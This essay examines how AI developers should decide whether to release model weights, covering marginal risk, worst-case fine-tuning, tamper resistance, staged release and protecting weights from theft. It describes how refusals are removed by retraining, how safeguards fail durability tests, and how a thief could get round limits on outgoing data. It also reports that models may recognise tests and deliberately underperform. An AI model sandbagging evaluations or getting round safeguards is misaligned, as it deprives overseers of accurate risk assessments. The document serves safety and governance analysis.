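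This method is clearly better than listing frightening things a model can say, because a model that repeats what is in any library adds little danger, however alarming its answers look. But Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't a complete way to decide on release. It doesn't compare the added risk with the benefits of releasing or the downsides of not releasing, and it covers only risks that somebody has thought of. Casper and colleagues still consider it unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

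A larger problem is that small increases in risk add up when developers apply the method repeatedly. Suppose every developer accepts any release that adds less than one percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, compared with the models already available. Twelve releases that each add half a point would raise the yearly chance by six points without anyone breaking the rule. A developer whose model would add two points could also stay within the rule by publishing it as a series of smaller improvements. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a slippery slope for a developer to judge each open release against its previous one.

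Comparing each release with a fixed baseline would show how risk accumulates across releases. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates comparisons with a world without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from comparisons with the most dangerous models already available. It finds that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use and recommends that they state it clearly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that fixed baselines could handicap a careful developer if others proceed with weaker safeguards. That is a fair concern about competition, but it doesn't reduce the total risk. A developer could report risk against both baselines and still argue that its own release adds little.

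Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors. OpenAI's framework, for example, allowed it to adjust its safeguards if a rival had released a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, provided that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. They also doubt that a company can judge the overall risk well, because it can't fully see a competitor's model and safeguards. Risk can also grow with the number of users, or when someone combines two models with different strengths.

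"Others will do it" is a sound argument when others have already published an equivalent model, but it is much weaker as a prediction, because every developer can make it. Suppose two developers each hold the untested model from the worked example. If both wait for the test, the public gets 9. If either publishes now, the public gets 5, whether or not the other does too. Each developer can truthfully say that its own release would do no extra harm if the other published. If both act on that reasoning, the public gets 5 instead of 9. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns of the same outcome, in which each company behaves recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to.

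A reply to the forum post *Marginal risk is BS* gives a more extreme case. In it, three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI system that could kill everyone, and the first to build one has a 10% chance of having made it safe. The chance of disaster is about 89%, yet removing one developer lowers it by less than three percentage points, so any of the three could call its own contribution small. The commenter was correcting the post's arithmetic, and agreed that such calculations ignore the possibility of coordination.

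### How far open models trail closed ones

Withholding a model's weights keeps an ability out of public hands only until someone else publishes a comparable model. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public estimate of how far open models lag the frontier in cyberattack skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

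The testers used 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones for experts. GLM-5.2 performed about as well on these as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The testers also used simulated networks, including a 32-step attack on a company that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far there as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. A long run cost roughly $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, which did not get as far. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a short task, but the testers got round this by asking again.

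AISI used only a few simulated networks, which lacked the active defenders a well-protected company would have. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it may have slightly overstated the lag. The estimate doesn't show how soon open models will match the large jump in cyber skills that two closed models made in April 2026. A later test suggests this may take longer. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber*, AISI and its American counterpart found that Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, and could not turn software flaws into working attacks at the hardest levels. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

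AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses outside data to put the gap in general abilities between open-weight and closed models at 4 to 8 months. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. The gap may be quite different for biology, where a mistake could kill far more people.

If the cyber gap holds, a leading developer that hosts its model instead of releasing the weights gains roughly half a year before others can download a similar model. Two months of testing fits easily into that time. A year's wait would probably be longer than that, so the developer would need to show what the extra months would achieve, such as repairs to widely used software.

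When a developer's model is well behind the leaders, other companies have already hosted comparable models for months and learned from their use. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend lighter checks for models well below the closed frontier and the most intensive checks for models that exceed it. But months of uneventful hosting are only partial evidence that releasing the weights is safe, because people who download them can run the model without the monitoring and safeguards that the hosted models had.

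## The evidence to demand before weights are released

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can retrain the model, connect it to new tools and share the result. Tests of the original model therefore reveal only part of what people could do with it, and few developers test for the rest. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the evaluation practices they propose for such models, and most met none.

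A preventive gate for releasing weights can proceed in seven steps:

1. Name the harms that the model might make possible.
2. Set the level of ability above which the developer will not publish the weights.
3. Test the model after changing it as a hostile owner could.
4. Compare the results with what people can already do using other models and tools.
5. Add a margin for error.
6. Choose a release channel, such as public weights or access for selected users.
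7. Record who decided, and on what evidence.

A developer should name the harms and set the threshold before it sees any scores, since it could otherwise put the threshold just above whatever the model achieved. Any of the steps can produce a false pass, in which the developer approves a model that is too dangerous to publish.

### Naming the harms

OpenAI's frontier safety framework sets out dangerous abilities and the safeguards each level requires. Under it, the company tracks three kinds of severe danger: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested how dangerous a hostile owner could make the model in biology and cyberattacks. They left out self-improvement because the model was not close to a dangerous level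 there and modest retraining seemed unlikely to change that.

That was a reasonable choice for a 2025 model, but it shows how a false pass can arise at the start, because later tests won't cover a harm the developer has left off its list. Tse and colleagues, for example, leave the loss of human control over AI off their framework's list of risks because they know of no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse than hosting does. A developer could reasonably disagree, since it can switch off a hosted model that misbehaves but not the copies other people have downloaded.

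Thinking Machines Lab, an American developer, took a broader view with its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes early access for four outside organisations. Scale AI tested for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for help with weapons and cyberattacks, and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage by the model itself. Outsiders with different specialities are probably the best check on an incomplete list of risks. Reports of how people have misused similar hosted models also help, because the companies hosting those models can see some of the abuse.

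### Why thresholds should be lower for open weights

OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The company can still offer a hosted model at that level, as it did with ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, because it controls the safeguards. People who download weights can run them without those safeguards.

Tse and colleagues therefore want lower thresholds for open weights. They ask developers to consider four dimensions together:

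- the deployment environment, meaning where people will run the model and under what oversight;
- the threat source, meaning who or what might cause harm with it;
- the enabling capability, meaning the most dangerous ability that a well-resourced owner could draw out of the weights;
- societal resilience, meaning how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm.

A model crosses the threshold when its abilities, users and surroundings together create more risk than society can absorb. Publishing the weights makes the surroundings less predictable and opens the model to every kind of user, so a less capable model can cross the threshold. Suppose a model can find flaws in hospital software. That ability might be tolerable in a hosted model whose developer checks customers' identities and keeps logs, but intolerable in public weights until hospitals have repaired their servers.

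The reasoning is sound, but Tse and colleagues call for a "holistic judgment" and give no formula for combining the dimensions. Two careful teams could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and a team eager to release it could persuade itself that release is justified. Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework, also publishes weights and so has an interest in thresholds that its own models can pass.

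The most likely cause of a false pass is that the developer borrowed a threshold written for a hosted model. Reviewers can catch this by asking whether the threshold would stay the same if every safeguard outside the weights disappeared.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Worst-case fine-tuning means retraining a model before release, as a hostile user might afterward, to measure the most dangerous ability it could gain. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, who could retrain gpt-oss but not build an equally good model from scratch.

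They first trained the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained one version to do as well as possible at biology using a web browser, and another to solve challenges from hacking contests.

For biology they compared the result with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with a version of OpenAI's hosted model o3 that did not refuse requests. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High level. For cyberattacks they compared it only with the ordinary o3, which rarely refused. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biotechnology risks, helped run further biology tests.

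| Tests | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI | One point better on one test, worse on the rest | Generally the best, often by a small amount |
| Biology, SecureBio | About equal on average | About 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1 |
| Cyberattacks | No better on any test | Not compared |

In biology, the retrained model answered written questions well but was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Retraining made little difference to its hacking ability. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 got through any of the five simulated networks without hints. Open models have improved at such attacks since 2025, so developers can't use that result to judge a model they want to publish now.

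Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to the biological abilities already available to the public, without substantially advancing them. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. OpenAI judged the overall level of risk in a wider process, not in the paper, so outsiders cannot tell how much the tests influenced the decision or which scores would have stopped the release.

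The argument from o3 also has a gap. The High level applies to OpenAI's models in general, and a developer that accepted the case for lower thresholds would need to know how far below High o3 was. A model roughly equal to o3 could be safe to host but too dangerous to publish.

Even so, this was a much harder test than most developers have attempted. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it after hostile retraining. Thinking Machines Lab has since fine-tuned Inkling to look for its worst-case abilities.

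A model can falsely pass these tests if the testers are less skilled or less patient than the attackers. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small, that their tools were basic, and that further training on the dangerous texts they had filtered out might have added more capability. Most of the model's failures in the hacking tests came from poor time management, clumsy use of tools or giving up too soon. Someone might fix these problems after release by writing better software around the model.

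Testers can look for such a gap by increasing their effort and checking whether the scores keep rising. Wallace and colleagues tried several ways of using more computing power, with little benefit. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional hacking problems. That many attempts would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live network, but a well-funded group could make them on its own machines. A second team using different methods would be a further check.

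### How safeguards can hide a larger model's abilities

Testing a model only with its safeguards in place becomes more misleading as models get larger. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measured the difference between models with and without their safeguards in two model families, including versions of Meta's Llama 3 with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters.

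Each model's score was the share of dangerous requests it complied with, multiplied by its accuracy on harmless questions about related science. In biology, accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest. Most of the models with safeguards complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, whereas the versions with the safeguards removed complied with up to 95%.

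If both the smallest and the largest model complied 95% of the time, their scores would be about 0.52 and 0.81. With safeguards on, nearly all the Llama models scored below 0.05, whatever their size. A developer that tested only guarded models would therefore get similarly reassuring results for weak and strong models. Removing the safeguards hardly changed the models' knowledge, so the safeguards had mostly blocked the use of knowledge that was still there.

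The score is only a rough measure of danger. A model may be worse at answering truly dangerous questions than harmless ones on the same subject, in which case the score overstates the risk. Results from two model families also can't establish a general law. But the remedy is for developers to run the same tests with and without safeguards and report both results, which requires few resources compared with training a large model.

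### Safeguards that have to survive retraining

Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard built into a model's weights survives later retraining or editing. Stronger tamper resistance would give developers less to fear from hostile owners of the weights, but ordinary refusal training provides very little.

Researchers have tried to do better with special training before release. Some methods aim to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour later. Others let it learn the behaviour but try to make its general abilities collapse as it does, leaving the attacker with a useless model. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced one of the best-known methods, TAR, and reported that it withstood thousands of steps of retraining, each a small update to the weights.

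In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested six recent defences against an attacker who continues the same hostile training for longer than usual. They applied the defences to four open-weight models and ran the training at three speeds. In all 72 runs, the defended model was more harmful at the end than at release. Its score on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1 rose by 0.372 on average. On one Llama model at the fastest speed, the defended versions ended up almost as harmful as the undefended one.

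Some defences were stronger than others. One kept harmfulness low on one of the models throughout, and in some runs the model became harmful only as its general abilities declined, which is a partial success for the defender. The models were also small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. But the defender is at a basic disadvantage because it must finalise its defence before release, and the attacker can then decide how long to train.

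Filtering the training data has held up better. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing documents that might contain knowledge related to biological weapons. Their stronger filter removed 8–9% of the documents. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

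The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of biological text. The defences that earlier researchers added after training failed within several hundred steps or fewer. An attacker has to teach the subject to a model that never learned it, because the model has no hidden knowledge to uncover.

However, the filtered models did well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer, as a search tool could in practice. O'Brien and colleagues found that another safeguard, circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's handling of dangerous topics, helped against this. But none of the defences they tried withstood retraining combined with supplied text. They add that somebody who can find the passage could also read it without the model, so the model may offer limited extra help. A highly capable model might still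 help that person apply the information.

The 10,000 steps also took only about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, far less computing than a seven-figure budget would buy. The result therefore doesn't show that a well-funded attacker would fail.

A partial filter may achieve much less. OpenAI filtered hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data, roughly halving several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a similarly capable OpenAI model whose biology data had not been cut this way, and found no clear difference on biology tests. To pass a release gate, the developer therefore has to show what the filtered model cannot do, not only that the data was filtered.

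Filtering may work when a dangerous ability depends on specialised knowledge, such as how to handle a particular virus. It is less suited to preventing cyberattacks, because the skills used to attack software overlap heavily with those used to write and repair it, and removing them could make a model much less useful.

The post *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* adds that an attacker may soon have an AI model to help with the engineering. Tamper resistance would then mainly determine how much an attack costs. A higher cost would stop some people, so tamper resistance can still be worth having, but a developer should state whom it expects to stop.

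### How durability tests mislead

A developer should be careful about accepting a report that a safeguard withstood thousands of steps of retraining as evidence for its own release gate. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) shows why. It re-examines two published defences, including TAR, mostly by repeating the original tests with small changes.

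The TAR model had supposedly lost its knowledge of biological weapons, and it scored about 25% on a four-choice test, the same as guessing. Qi and colleagues repeated three of the original attacks five times each, varying only the random elements of the training. In the most successful attacks, the score rose above 60%, close to the model's score before the defence was applied. The original results were within the range they found, so the first team had reported real runs that were unusually favourable to the defence.

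An attacker can keep trying, so an attack that usually fails may still succeed eventually. If each attempt independently has a one-in-five chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A test consisting of a single attempt would have an 80% chance of recording a pass.

Qi and colleagues also found that an earlier version of the TAR model scored above 45%, without any retraining, when they changed the question format and read its full answers. Training the later version on material unrelated to weapons brought back much of the supposedly lost knowledge. The knowledge must have been in the weights all along. They also object to averaging results over many attacks, because an attacker needs only one that works.

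Multiple-choice tests can also overstate what a model knows. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on a widely used set of biology questions, and they removed questions that other models could guess from the answer choices alone.

Results from different studies are hard to compare because researchers use different attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) offers a common set of attacks and defences. Developers could run such a set on the model they intend to publish instead of relying on a paper about a different one.

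Qi and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from makers of safes. A safe rated TL-15 has withstood an expert using a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, but the rating doesn't cover longer attacks or better tools. Developers who claim tamper resistance should likewise state the kinds of attack, the amount of training and the number of repeated attempts they tested. Reviewers should ask for the worst result as well as the average.

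### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Tse and colleagues, drawing on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio and colleagues, warn that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A model that recognises a test of dangerous abilities might refuse or deliberately give poor answers. Testers would then record a low score for an ability that a later user could bring out.

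Refusals are fairly easy to spot. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on one set of questions about biological threats because it declined to answer them. After retraining, it scored higher than the human experts. Deliberately poor answers are harder to catch because they can look like ignorance.

Testers can give a model the same task twice, once as an obvious test and once disguised as ordinary work, and compare the scores. They can read its written reasoning for signs that it has noticed the test, although that reasoning may be incomplete. They can also look for odd patterns, such as solving hard problems but failing easier ones of the same type. Apollo Research looked for this kind of test awareness in Inkling.

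Worst-case fine-tuning gives some protection too, because it rewards the model for correct answers. If a small amount of training produces a very large jump in scores, the model probably had the ability already. But an ability that nobody thought to train for could stay hidden.

### Comparing fairly and leaving a margin

After testers measure what a retrained model can do, they have to compare it with existing models to work out its marginal risk. The comparison is fair only if the other models are retrained in a similar way. Wallace and colleagues retrained gpt-oss but not the open-weight models they compared it with, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was. This error was cautious, since it could lead a developer to hold back a harmless model but was unlikely to lead one to release a dangerous model.

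The comparison with o3 in biology could instead understate the danger of releasing a model's weights. Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 that never refused, as a stand-in for what an attacker might get by tricking the public version or splitting a dangerous request into harmless parts. If those tricks work less well than they assumed, the public does not really have access to the unguarded o3, and releasing a model that matches it would add to what attackers can do. Testers can check this by trying to get the same help from the hosted model as ordinary customers.

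Comparisons also go out of date quickly. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late to be included in SecureBio's tests of gpt-oss. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026 on its general index of ability. A developer should therefore date its list of comparison models and update it just before release. The list should include only models that people can already use.

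The margin for error has to cover both noisy tests and later improvements. Some confidence intervals in OpenAI's study were several percentage points wide. Casper and colleagues point out that a little retraining or several rounds of reasoning can raise a model's abilities well above what standard tests show, and that researchers don't yet understand these untapped abilities well in open-weight models.

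For example, a developer might decide not to publish any model that scores 60 or more on a test of dangerous skills. Its retrained model scores 50, with a margin of error of 4 points. The developer expects better tools to add up to 10 points over the next two years. In the worst case the model would reach 50 + 4 + 10 = 64, so the developer would not publish it. The developer could still host the model, test it again as tools improve and withdraw it if the score came too close to 60.

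The model here would wrongly pass if the developer allowed for the 4 points of statistical error but not the 10 for later tools. The developer can check its 10-point estimate by retesting a two-year-old model with today's tools and comparing the result with the original score. If old models have typically gained 15 points, a margin of 10 is too small.

### Choosing a release channel

Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. A developer may publish the weights of a green-zone model, because the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even if someone retrains the model for harm. A yellow-zone model is tolerable only with further measures, such as access for vetted researchers or staged release, in which the developer widens access in steps and makes a decision before each one. The developer suspends the release of a red-zone model.

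In 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages, publishing larger and larger versions over about nine months. Developers of today's far more capable models tend to vary who gets access instead, and they did so in very different ways in three 2026 releases.

| Model | Before wider release | What the developer then offered | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | Two weeks of tests with vetted security partners | Public weights | No |
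| Inkling | In-house tests, four outside testers and a fine-tuning study | Public weights | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview | No wider release | Access for selected organisations | Yes |

Z.AI delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 because the model had become much better at cybersecurity. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who believed it was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay. Z.AI also published a register of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source software projects. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.AI released the weights under an MIT licence after two weeks of safety evaluation with its partners.

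The delay gave outsiders a chance to find problems while Z.AI could still act on them. But 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects is about nine per project, and two weeks is very little time for volunteers to fix nine flaws and persuade users to install the fixes. The register counts identified flaws, which may not yet be fixed. Z.AI had also trained the model to reject malicious requests, but anyone who has the weights can try to remove that safeguard. Tse and colleagues present the release as a good example of choosing a channel, but Z.AI is a co-author, so the assessment is not independent.

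Thinking Machines Lab had an easier decision because Inkling was not among the most capable models. The company's in-house tests covered dangerous knowledge, general misuse, and harmful requests in 17 languages as text, images and audio. Inkling's results were similar to those of other open-weight models. The company accepted that similar results weren't sufficient, and also considered whether Inkling might make existing dangers easier to exploit, for example because people can customise it. It concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk. That conclusion depends on what was already public, and would not show that a much stronger model was safe.

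Claude Mythos Preview was a much stronger model. As Thinking Machines Lab recounts, Anthropic reported in April 2026 that the model had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser, and had written working exploits without human guidance. It was one of the two closed models behind the jump in cyber skills that AISI observed that month. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, so defenders could start repairing software while the company could still cut anyone off, but defenders without access had to wait or use a weaker model.

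For a model with abilities like these, restricted access is better until software makers have had time to repair the flaws. Z.AI's two weeks would be more convincing if the company had tied them to a result, such as repairs to the most widely used programs. Thinking Machines Lab proposes widening access only when the evidence supports it, and Özcan and colleagues also want openness to depend on demonstrated safety.

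In a staged release, a stage that turns up no problems should not count as a success if nobody looked hard for them. Partners may have had too little time, or may have tested only the version with safeguards. Before each stage, the developer should write down which findings would stop the next one. Afterwards, it should report what the partners tried as well as what they found.

### Recording who decides

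A record of the release decision guards against failures that no test can detect, such as the missed test that led Microsoft to withdraw WizardLM-2. The record should name the person who approved the release and anyone who objected. The approver should have the power to refuse and should not be responsible for meeting the launch date.

The record should also identify exactly which version of the model the testers examined. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of gpt-oss with similar abilities to the released one. This is a sensible way to save time, but a late change to the training could make a passing result meaningless. Tse and colleagues recommend rerunning the affected tests whenever the training data, training methods, architecture, tools or form of release change materially. A developer can rerun a short set of the most important tests on the file it is about to upload.

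Outside auditors need full access to the weights, because they can't otherwise try the changes a hostile owner could make. They should also be able to see the threshold, the date the developer set it, and the worst test results. From these they should be able to name at least one result that would have kept the weights private.

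## Protecting weights that are not meant to leave the developer

Deciding to keep a model's weights private achieves little if somebody then steals them. Strengthening security after a theft does not recover the stolen copy, so a developer should not create weights whose theft would be unacceptable until it can protect them.

Developers mostly learn how dangerous a model is by testing it, and by then the weights already exist. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before deployment for a model with High abilities, and during development for one with Critical abilities. In early August 2026, the company found that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, an upcoming model. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it then strengthened the encryption and other protections around its more capable models' weights,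 and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed Astra as the company's first Critical model in cybersecurity.

OpenAI was right to pause the work, but the weights already existed by then. If a spy had copied an early version of Astra in July, the August measures would have come too late. A developer can reduce this risk by basing its security on the abilities it expects a model to have, with a margin for surprises. It also has to start early, since some of the strongest measures may take years to put in place.

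### RAND's five security levels

Most developers who discuss weight security use a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND. RAND defines each security level (SL) on this scale by the attackers it should usually stop. The report draws on interviews with more than 30 experts and lists 38 ways to steal weights, from attacking out-of-date software to bribing staff. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods against other targets.

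| Level | Attackers | Examples of added protection |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights kept only on servers, with every copy monitored |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights without easily copying them, two independent layers of security |
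| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their few top-priority operations | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. Strength in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another, so a well-guarded data centre is of little use if an engineer has left a second copy of the weights on an ordinary server.

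The extra layers help only if they fail independently. If each layer had an independent 20% chance of failing, two would both fail 4% of the time and four would all fail 0.16% of the time. An administrator with access to several layers, or a flaw in software they share, could defeat them all at once.

In 2024 RAND judged that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to write down what that level requires, but much work remains between writing a standard and running a data centre that meets it. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but much less about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an operation that a top state had made a priority. A developer's claim to have reached SL4 is therefore harder to assess than a claim to have reached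 SL2.

### What developers promise at each level of ability

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve developer safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that weight security is a common part of them. Signatories of the EU's code of practice also commit to protecting models from unauthorised release, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025). These commitments differ a good deal in how much protection they require and when they require it.

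Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends a RAND security level for each dangerous ability. It adds an intermediate level, SL2+, with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

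| Ability | Google DeepMind's recommendation | Anthropic's own plan | Anthropic's recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known biological or chemical weapons | SL2+ | Current safeguards or stronger | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replacing the scarce experts needed to design new ones | No separate level | Current safeguards, applied to more uses | Roughly SL4 |
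| High-impact cyberattacks | SL2+ | No separate threshold | No separate threshold |
| Automating AI research | SL3 for a substantial speed-up, SL4 for full automation | Ambitious security research and full logs of critical development work | Roughly SL4 |

Google DeepMind argues that SL2+ security is enough for models with dangerous biological capabilities because the people who would gain most from them are unlikely to be able to steal them. That is probably true, but a more capable gang could steal the weights and publish them. Google DeepMind also argues that automated defences and social adaptation could limit the damage from cyberattacks after a theft, but this would work only if somebody knows about the theft or defenders improve quickly enough anyway.

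Another clause weakens the recommendations by letting Google DeepMind treat its security as adequate if it matches or exceeds what other developers apply to similar models. If every developer used that test, they could all end up with security as weak as the least careful one's.

When Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause in 2026, it also stopped promising to meet a RAND security level regardless of what other developers do, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic replies that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development. For security, this argument has some force when several developers have equivalent models, since a thief can choose the worst-guarded one, but little when a developer's model has no equivalent. Anthropic partly accepts this. It promises that if it has clear evidence that no competitor will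 soon have a comparable model, it will delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong safety case.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether developers keep these promises. *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, could only estimate the companies' security levels because nobody states them publicly. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, with redactions. It must obtain an outside review only if the trust that oversees the company asks for one, or if a report is extensively redacted and covers a model that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether they worked.

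OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists encryption, continuous monitoring and approval by several people among its protections for unreleased weights. It also cites general information-security standards such as ISO 27001, but these don't specify which attackers a company can stop. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* recommends that OpenAI make its thresholds measurable and externally enforceable, tell the authorities when a model crosses one, and end its leaders' power to override the internal group that advises on safeguards.

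Mock thefts would provide better evidence. RAND's SL4 includes repeated attempts by testers to get the weights out, and a developer could let an independent reviewer see how far they got. If the testers succeeded, the developer should not proceed. Even if they failed, a foreign intelligence agency might still succeed.

### What a limit on outgoing data buys

Weights have one advantage for the defender, which is their size. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so the time needed to send it over a connection is

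time in seconds = 8,000,000,000,000 ÷ bits per second

Copying one terabyte of weights out of the developer's network takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second and about nine days at 10 megabits a second. If staff notice the transfer and cut it off after 12 hours, the thief has all of the weights at the faster rate but only about 5% of them at the slower one.

| Outgoing limit | Time to send 1 terabyte | Share gone after 12 hours |
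|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | All of it |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | All of it |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 54% |
| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days | 5% |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 0.5% |

If uploads are limited to 10 megabits a second, a thief has only 5% of the weights file after about half a day, and that part is useless without most of the rest. If nobody stops the transfer, the thief has the whole file on the tenth day. The limit helps only if the developer detects the theft and responds in time. According to RAND, most persistent, well-resourced attackers remain inside a network for years before anyone discovers them, far longer than the nine days the limit provides.

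A thief can also adapt to the limit. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size would cut the time needed from nine days to a little over two. A thief could also avoid a visible surge by using only a tenth of the allowed flow and finishing in 93 days. The model would probably still be valuable by then, since open models have recently trailed closed ones by several months. Staff therefore have to check what data is leaving as well as how much.

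The developer can lower the limit on outgoing data only as far as its customers' traffic allows. A token of text takes up about four bytes, so a million people each receiving ten tokens a second need about 320 megabits a second. At that rate, a thief could copy out a terabyte of weights in seven hours. If the developer serves those customers from 1,000 separate clusters, each with its own copy of the weights, each cluster needs only 0.32 megabits a second. A thief who controls one cluster would then need 289 days, but one who controls them all could take a different piece from each and still finish in seven hours.

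This may help explain why RAND's experts disagreed so strongly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they would fail and harm legitimate users. A developer that sells images or video can't tighten the limit as much, because these need far more data than text.

A limit on network traffic also doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive, since a terabyte drive fits in a pocket. The limit doesn't protect know-how either. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that an employee can give away some research ideas in a brief conversation. A thief with those ideas would still need the data and computing power to train a model, which is why the weights deserve the strictest protection.

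### Lost access and lost weights

In April 2026 a handful of people in a private chat group gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account that one member worked for an outside contractor and that the group guessed where to find the model. They reportedly did not use it for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems.

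The group could use the model but did not have a copy of its weights, so Anthropic could still revoke their access, despite the word "leaked" in the headline. A developer can recover from unauthorized access if it revokes that access before anyone misuses it, but it can at best contain stolen weights.

But the developer can only cut off intruders it knows about, and this group had been using the model continuously and still had access when Bloomberg reported the story. Intruders can also keep the answers they collect and train another model on them. RAND includes this technique, called distillation, in its list of 38 ways to steal weights because it can reproduce some of a model's abilities without the weight file.

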